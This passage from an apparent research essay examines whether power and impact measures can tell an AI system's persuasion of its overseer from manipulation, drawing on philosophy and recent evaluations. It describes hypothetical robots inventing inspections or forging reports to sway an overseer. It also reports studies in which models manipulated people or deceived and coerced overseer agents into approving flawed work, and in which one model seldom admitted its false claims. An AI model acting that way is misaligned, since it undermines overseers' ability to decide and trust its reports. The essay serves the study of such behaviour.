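The model is deliberately simple, and Oberman doesn't test it on people. In each round, the person either follows the advice or does what they would have done without it. They can't infer from a suggested turn that there must be traffic ahead and then choose a third route. Oberman shows that people who can learn from messages in this way would keep at least as much power. Reliance in the model depends on flattery and never on whether the advice is good, so the model can't distinguish well-earned trust from dependence. It also leaves out the possibility that people lose skill through lack of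 practice.

The model also leaves out changes in what a person wants. Its overall index of disempowerment is based on the person's initial goal. It takes what they could have achieved for that goal at the start without an adviser, and subtracts what they could achieve for it now, given how the adviser actually behaves. This assumes that the person is still pursuing the initial goal. For the overseer who now wants the robot in A, the index would show no loss, because they could still put the robot in B if they tried. Extending the index to changed wants would mean scoring what people go on to do, and deciding whether their initial goal should still be the standard.

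### Whether gains and losses have to balance

The power an influencer gains does not always come from the person it influences. In Oberman's example with the two tasks, it does. At reliance ε, the adviser can change a fraction ε of what the person does, and the person can no longer guarantee that same fraction of the value. The gain matches the loss because there is only one choice to make and the adviser pushes against what the person wants. Stavrianos's theorem about constant-sum games also requires opposed interests, as well as fixed goals.

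Four cases from the building show what can happen otherwise. The table gives the number of rooms the robot can enter and the number of options open to the person it influences. The overseer's options are the rooms they could let the robot into, and the student's are the two vocations.

| What the robot does | Robot's options | Person's options | Does the person's initial goal still get its way? |
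| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persuades a vetoing overseer to open every room | 1 → 3 | 3 → 3 | no |
| Makes a permissive overseer so keen on A that they destroy the other keys | 3 → 1 | 3 → 1 | no |
| Shows a permissive overseer the lost key to a fourth room | 3 → 4 | 3 → 4 | yes |
| Talks the student out of medicine | 3 → 3 | 2 → 2 | no |

In the first row, only the robot gains options, and the overseer keeps all of theirs. Both lose options in the second row and both gain them in the third, so power is not a fixed quantity that passes from one to the other. The student's conversion changes neither party's number of options. Judged by their current goals, none of the four people has lost anything.

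Oberman also describes a case in which more reliance on the adviser hurts both the adviser and the person. Suppose the adviser wants the person to do the hard task but can only recommend the easy one. If the person follows its advice 40% of the time, they do the hard task only 60% of the time. Oberman therefore requires that the adviser be able to recommend anything the person could do.

So someone assessing an AI system has to measure the system's power and people's power separately. A large gain in the system's options doesn't prove that anyone has lost power, and people can lose power without the system gaining any. A person's score is also hard to interpret unless the assessor states which goals it was measured against. Using all possible goals is reasonable for measuring lost access or growing reliance, because the assessor doesn't need to know what people want. But that measure can't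 detect a change in what someone wants if their options stay the same. To detect that, the assessor has to compare what the person does now with what they wanted before, and then judge whether the change was for the worse.

Even when both sides gain, people may object to how the gains are divided. Heitzig and Potham give the example of an AI system that does research and shares everything it finds. People gain new options, but the system gains more because only it can understand some of the findings. A measure of what each can achieve would show no loss for either side. But if the people and the system later disagreed, the people would be in a weaker position than before.

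## Whether a measure can tell rational persuasion from manipulation

Suppose the overseer keeps room B locked because of a gas leak. The robot can get them to unlock it by showing them an engineer's report that the room is now safe, or by inventing a fire inspection. Most people would call the first persuasion and the second manipulation. But if both messages get the overseer to unlock the same doors, they lead to the same POWER and incur the same impact penalty. Adding the overseer's wants and beliefs to the state doesn't help tell the two apart if both messages change those in the same way.

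### Equal transitions, equal scores

This holds for far more than POWER and impact penalties. Let the robot be in state s = (x, θ), write a for the sound argument and b for the trick, and suppose that

P(x′, θ′ | x, θ, a) = P(x′, θ′ | x, θ, b) for every x′ and θ′

Suppose also that every goal in the measure is a reward for being in certain states. The message then affects attainable utility only through these probabilities, so attainable utility is the same for a and b, whatever the reward function. Expected POWER is therefore the same after either message, and so is any penalty that compares attainable utility after speaking with attainable utility after staying silent. For empowerment, the two messages are channel inputs that produce the same distribution of outputs, so being able to send both adds no empowerment over being able to send one. Measures of shifts in wants compare the probabilities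 of θ′, which are equal by assumption, so they give the same result for both messages. Dahl's M is also the same if the overseer acts on θ′.

Any score calculated from these probabilities alone must be the same for both messages, so the conclusion also covers measures that nobody has proposed yet. Letting rewards depend on the message as well as the state would allow a goal to include "don't send b", but whoever writes that goal must already know that b is the manipulative message. If the rewards for a and b are instead drawn independently from the same distribution, the two messages' average scores are equal again.

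The premise requires a trick and a sound argument to have exactly the same effects, which is rare and becomes less likely the more the model records. Critics can therefore look for something else the model should record, and what that is depends on what manipulation is.

### What makes influence manipulative

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most definitions of manipulation into three groups, which define it as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure. It treats covert influence as a version of the first. All three kinds of definition have counterexamples.

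| Account | Manipulation is influence that | A case that doesn't fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bypassing reason | works without engaging the person's reasoning | a sceptical politician quotes Scripture so that religious voters will infer a shared faith |
| Covertness | the person isn't aware of | a teenager openly nags a parent for a new phone |
| Trickery | leads the person into a false belief or another faulty state of mind | friends press someone to smoke without telling any lies |
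| Pressure | puts a cost on refusing, short of coercion | Iago deceives Othello while posing as a friend |

The politician example comes from Gorin's *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (2014). The plan works only because the voters reason about what they hear. Loosening a definition to avoid one counterexample can create another. A definition that requires only some non-rational influence would count graphic pictures in anti-smoking campaigns and dressing up for a job interview as manipulation. Some philosophers define manipulation as trickery or pressure, which covers more cases but leaves unclear what the two have in common. Shlomo Cohen argues that no set of conditions captures every case and that manipulation has no sharp boundary. If so, a measure could at best give a degree of manipulation, even with perfect information.

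The philosopher Joseph Raz wrote that "manipulation, unlike coercion, does not interfere with a person's options" but perverts the way the person decides. This helps explain why option-based measures have such trouble detecting manipulation. If the robot threatens the overseer, it makes some of their options worse, but if it tricks them, they may have the same options as before and choose differently among them.

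Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, looks instead at why the influencer chose a method. On this account, manipulators choose a method to be effective, not to show the other person good reasons. The same words, such as "You promised to give it to me!", can be manipulative as part of a guilt trip and innocent in an ordinary conversation.

Klenk's account implies that a robot that sends whichever message works more often is manipulating the overseer even when the honest message works better. Manipulation is then a feature of the robot's policy, and an investigator could test for it by making the dishonest message more effective and checking whether the robot switches to it. The transition probabilities of a single message don't show whether the robot would switch.

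*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) separates four criteria for manipulation: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would raise its reward in training. It has intent if it makes sense to describe it as planning how the influence will serve its objective. Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. One proposed test for harm is whether the person would have been better off without the system's action.

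A model with states, probabilities and rewards can show whether a system has an incentive to manipulate someone, and it can show harm once someone has chosen how to measure it. Intent depends on how the system plans, and covertness depends on what the person notices. Such models usually leave out both. None of these four criteria (incentive, harm, intent and covertness) is enough alone to identify manipulation. For example, a system may never act on an incentive to manipulate, and it could also manipulate someone by chance without having one. Asking people whether they noticed being influenced may prompt them to say yes.

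Requiring manipulation to be harmful is contentious because some apparent manipulation is beneficial, such as making organ donation the default on a form. But if the definition dropped harm and covered all intentional influence, it would include a program that chooses maths exercises to help students learn, since the program's purpose is to change what they believe.

### Adding reasons and memories to the state

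The engineer's report and the invented inspection leave the overseer with different memories and reasons. An overseer who received the report can explain why room B is safe, while one who remembers being told about an inspection may lock the room again when no inspector arrives. If θ includes these memories and reasons, the transition probabilities no longer match, so the equal-transitions argument doesn't apply.

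This separates the two messages without showing which is worse. As with the student's vocation, the robot's POWER rises because it can choose between two states of mind. Swapping the labels on the two memories doesn't change that POWER, so the measure rates a mind that holds good reasons the same as one that holds invented reasons.

A skilful trick might leave the same memory as rational persuasion. If the robot forges the engineer's report, the overseer remembers a report and would give the same reason for unlocking the door as if the report were real. The modeller could still record who wrote the report as part of the physical outcome x.

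Gorin describes a case in which even that would not be enough. Someone plans to tell an outrageous lie in two months' time, and spends those months winning the victim's trust with sensible advice, sound arguments and easily checked facts. Then they have to leave the country and never tell the lie. Gorin thinks the would-be liar was manipulating the victim throughout, although everything the victim learned was true. One could reply that the would-be liar was only preparing to manipulate. But if Gorin is right, the difference between this person and a good friend is a plan that never affected anything the victim was told. The state would then have to record the influencer's plans as well, and someone would have to mark which plans are manipulative.

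### Asking whether the influence tracks the truth

Another approach is to compare what the overseer believes with the facts. Suppose room B is in fact safe half the time. The sound argument convinces the overseer that it is safe in 80% of the cases where it is and 10% of the cases where it isn't. The trick convinces them in 45% of both. The overall rates are

argument: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45

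trick: 0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.45

If the model leaves out whether the room is safe, the two messages have the same transition probabilities. Adding that fact to the state separates them:

| Result | Sound argument | Trick |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Convinced, and the room is safe | 0.40 | 0.225 |
| Convinced, but the room is not safe | 0.05 | 0.225 |
| Not convinced, but the room is safe | 0.10 | 0.275 |
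| Not convinced, and the room is not safe | 0.45 | 0.275 |

A simple score for truth-tracking is

T = P(convinced | the claim is true) − P(convinced | the claim is false)

This is 0.7 for the argument and 0 for the trick. It has the same form as Dahl's M, with the truth of the claim in place of the influencer's action. The overseer ends up right about the room 85% of the time after the argument and 50% of the time after the trick. In terms of information, their belief carries about 0.40 bits about the room's safety in the first case and none in the second. Unlike a record of memories, this gives a reason to prefer one message to the other. (The arithmetic about the building in this section comes from no published source.)

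The test has to apply to the beliefs people form rather than the statements they hear. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, someone who doesn't want you to board a plane tells you about real recent crashes. If the stories would frighten you equally whether or not your flight was dangerous, T for the belief "this flight is dangerous" is 0, even though every statement was true.

T can be low in real conversations. In the experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models persuaded people 81% of the time when arguing for the truth and 71% of the time when arguing against it, which gives a T of about 0.1. People with little confidence in their own answer were roughly as easy to move towards a wrong answer as towards a right one. These figures come from exploratory analyses, and the analyses planned in advance found only limited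 evidence of an advantage for the truth.

A low T doesn't show that the models used tricks, because the listeners may have been unable to check the arguments. But if audiences can't screen out inaccurate claims, as *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) points out, accuracy will depend mainly on the people who build and deploy the AI. In that study, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

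A high T doesn't prove that the influence was honest, either. Suppose the robot checks room B first and invents the inspection only if the room is safe. It then convinces the overseer in 45% of true cases and no false ones, so T is 0.45 even though the inspection never happened. The prosecutor's investigation has a T of about 0.57, although it is designed to win as many convictions as possible. Gorin also imagines a candidate who cares only about global warming and wins office by arguing well for whatever else is popular. Even if those policies are the right ones, Gorin thinks the candidate has manipulated the voters. T is therefore better evidence of whether influence leaves people well informed than of whether it is manipulative.

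Desires are harder to test than beliefs. If the medical student wants to be a doctor because they believe they would enjoy hospital work, we can ask whether the robot's influence on that belief tracks the truth. But if the robot makes the student care more about prayer than medicine without changing any of their beliefs, there may be no fact for the new desire to match, in which case T is undefined. Someone who thinks some lives are objectively more worth wanting could judge the desire by that standard, but the score would then depend on a contested theory of the good life.

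The philosopher Robert Noggle has suggested that desires and emotions have standards, as beliefs do. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion falls short if it doesn't suit the situation, and a pattern of attention falls short if it dwells on things that matter little to the choice. Philosophers who take this approach disagree about whether the standard should be objective or the influencer's own. Others define manipulation as influence that fails to track reasons, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this definition is hard to assess until someone specifies whether those reasons are objective or subjective, moral or prudential.

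A more practical option is to ask people what they want to want. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a platform could ask users how much time they would like to spend on it next month, and ask them after a change whether they approve of the change. This would catch some unwanted influence, but it wouldn't distinguish Bob's conversion to conspiracy theories from Diana's conversion to exercise, because both object when the AI system first acts and approve afterwards.

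### Following the causal path

Two messages can also produce the same result by different routes. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, use this idea to remove an agent's incentive to manipulate. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a good reward for and easy to damage through deliberate action. They give people's political beliefs as a possible example. They draw a causal influence diagram, a graph with arrows from the agent's action to whatever it affects, and from there to the reward. The agent can have an incentive to control a delicate state Z only if the graph contains a path from the action through Z to the reward.

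Ordinary training scores an action a by its total reward, U(a, Z_a), where Z_a is how the delicate state develops after a. The path-specific objective scores it by

U(a, Z_ā)

where Z_ā is how the delicate state would have developed under a default action ā. The agent's own effect on Z therefore can't raise its score.

In the paper's example, an agent is trying to reach an ice-cream before it melts. The long route gives a reward of 1. The short route gives 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in. An agent with the path-specific objective plans as though the person will stay where they are, so it takes the long route. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short one.

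If the overseer's opinion is the delicate state and silence is the default action, the robot gets no credit for changing the overseer's mind, whether by argument or by trick. The objective therefore doesn't distinguish the two messages. It could also discourage useful speech. If a warning about the gas leak protects the overseer only by changing what they believe, the robot has no reason to give it.

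A more detailed diagram could separate the two messages. Suppose the engineer's report convinces the overseer 45% of the time through the evidence it contains, and the invented inspection convinces them 45% of the time through false urgency. If the designer cuts only the path through urgency, the report's effect stays at 0.45 and the inspection's falls to zero. The total effects are equal, so this distinction uses information that the transition probabilities don't contain. It is the most direct answer to the equal-transitions argument, and it could also work for desires, because it doesn't require them to be true or false. But the designer has to decide which paths are legitimate, and philosophers who disagree about manipulation largely disagree about that.

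Measuring the influence along each path is also hard. Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments alone can't identify the path-specific effects their method needs beyond a single time step, so a designer has to add assumptions or use a simulation. In the overseer's case, the designer needs a model of what the overseer would have thought if they had received the evidence without the urgency.

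Removing the incentive to change people doesn't stop the system from changing them. Farquhar and colleagues tested their objective in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender, where users become more interested in whatever they see. The objective slowed the drift in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy, but it didn't stop the drift, and even random recommendations caused some. Context swapping, which moves recommenders between groups of users, looked effective at first because it slowed learning, but it eventually led to more drift. Farquhar and colleagues therefore say their method makes an agent safe only if the agent's unintended effects on the delicate state are unlikely to be bad, which they think is hard to prove.

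### How current evaluations draw the line

Some evaluations don't separate persuasion from manipulation. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) treats a significant shift in opinion as a sign of "successful persuasion and manipulation". In its attitude-reversal experiment, success rates for six models ranged from 82% to 99%. By this rule, a model can score as high for correcting someone's mistaken opinion as for persuading them to adopt one.

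*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, March 2026) also recorded how Gemini 3 Pro tried to influence people. The Google DeepMind study had 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Each participant rated their view of a public policy, an investment or a health supplement on a scale from 0 to 100, then either talked to the model or read cards that argued for one side. The model always had a hidden goal. In one version the researchers told it to use manipulative cues, and in the other they told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation.

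The researchers measured outcomes by whether people changed their views and whether they acted on them, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment. To assess the process, they had another language model search the policy conversations for eight cues, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when Gemini had instructions to use them and in 8.8% when it didn't.

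Despite this, the researchers found no significant difference in outcomes between the two versions on policy questions, though both changed views more than the cards did. This comes close to a real case of equal transitions, although it doesn't prove that the effects were identical. A measure based only on changes in belief would have missed the extra cues. In the other two subjects, the instructions did affect some outcomes, leading more people to strengthen their existing view about investments and more people to reverse their view about supplements.

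Using more cues didn't reliably produce more influence. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with a lower chance of changing someone's view, while maligning other groups and casting doubt on the person's environment were associated with a higher chance. These are only correlations. Counting cues also has the weakness Klenk describes, because an appeal to fear may be a fair warning and a misleading selection of true facts may contain no cue.

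*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, November 2026) studies how AI agents influence one another. In three of its settings, one agent asks an overseer agent to approve a data-handling proposal, a piece of code or a research report, and each request contains a flaw that justifies rejection. The researchers told the first agent to use persuasion (arguments and framing), deception (false claims) or coercion (threats and costs). The table shows the rise in approvals, in percentage points.

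| Method | All runs with the instruction | Only runs that followed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Persuasion | 18.9 | 17.7 |
| Deception | 31.2 | 35.5 |
| Coercion | 5.7 | 15.0 |

Part of each rise may come from extra chances to approve, because an instructed agent could keep trying after a rejection, while the comparison runs ended at the first decision.

Approval rates alone would not have shown which method an agent used. Smith and colleagues therefore had language models check the agent's claims against the documents in the scenario, and afterwards asked the agent whether it had said anything it believed to be false. They also logged the tools it used to impose costs on the overseer. Although the persuasion instructions forbade fabrication, 57% of the conversations with those instructions contained a false claim. The last column excludes these conversations, and the effect of persuasion is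 still almost as large.

Each kind of evidence has gaps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 admitted to its false claims only 18% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro always did. The documents can't be used to check claims they neither support nor contradict, which were common in the code reviews. The overseer's stated reasons are also unreliable. Overseers never cited a threat as their reason for approving, but Smith and colleagues suggest that the arguments accompanying the threats may have given them a face-saving way to back down. A model that adds the overseer's reasons to its state could therefore record the wrong ones.

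Every request in these three settings deserved rejection, so the study measures how often influence leads an overseer to the wrong decision. Calculating T would also require requests that deserved approval, to see whether the same methods work equally well for them.

Two other projects come closer to measuring intent and covertness. *CogManip* (2026) compares a model's private reasoning with what it tells the user. For instance, it records a fabrication when the model states a figure as fact but its reasoning contains no solid evidence for it. The comparison is useful evidence of intent as long as the written reasoning reflects how the model chose its answer.

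*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tests whether telling users about a model's manipulative tactics during a conversation changes how far their beliefs shift. If the influence disappears once people know about it, it depended on their not knowing, but influence that persists may still be manipulative. Klenk gives the example of house buyers who know that an estate agent is using the smell of fresh cookies to manipulate them.
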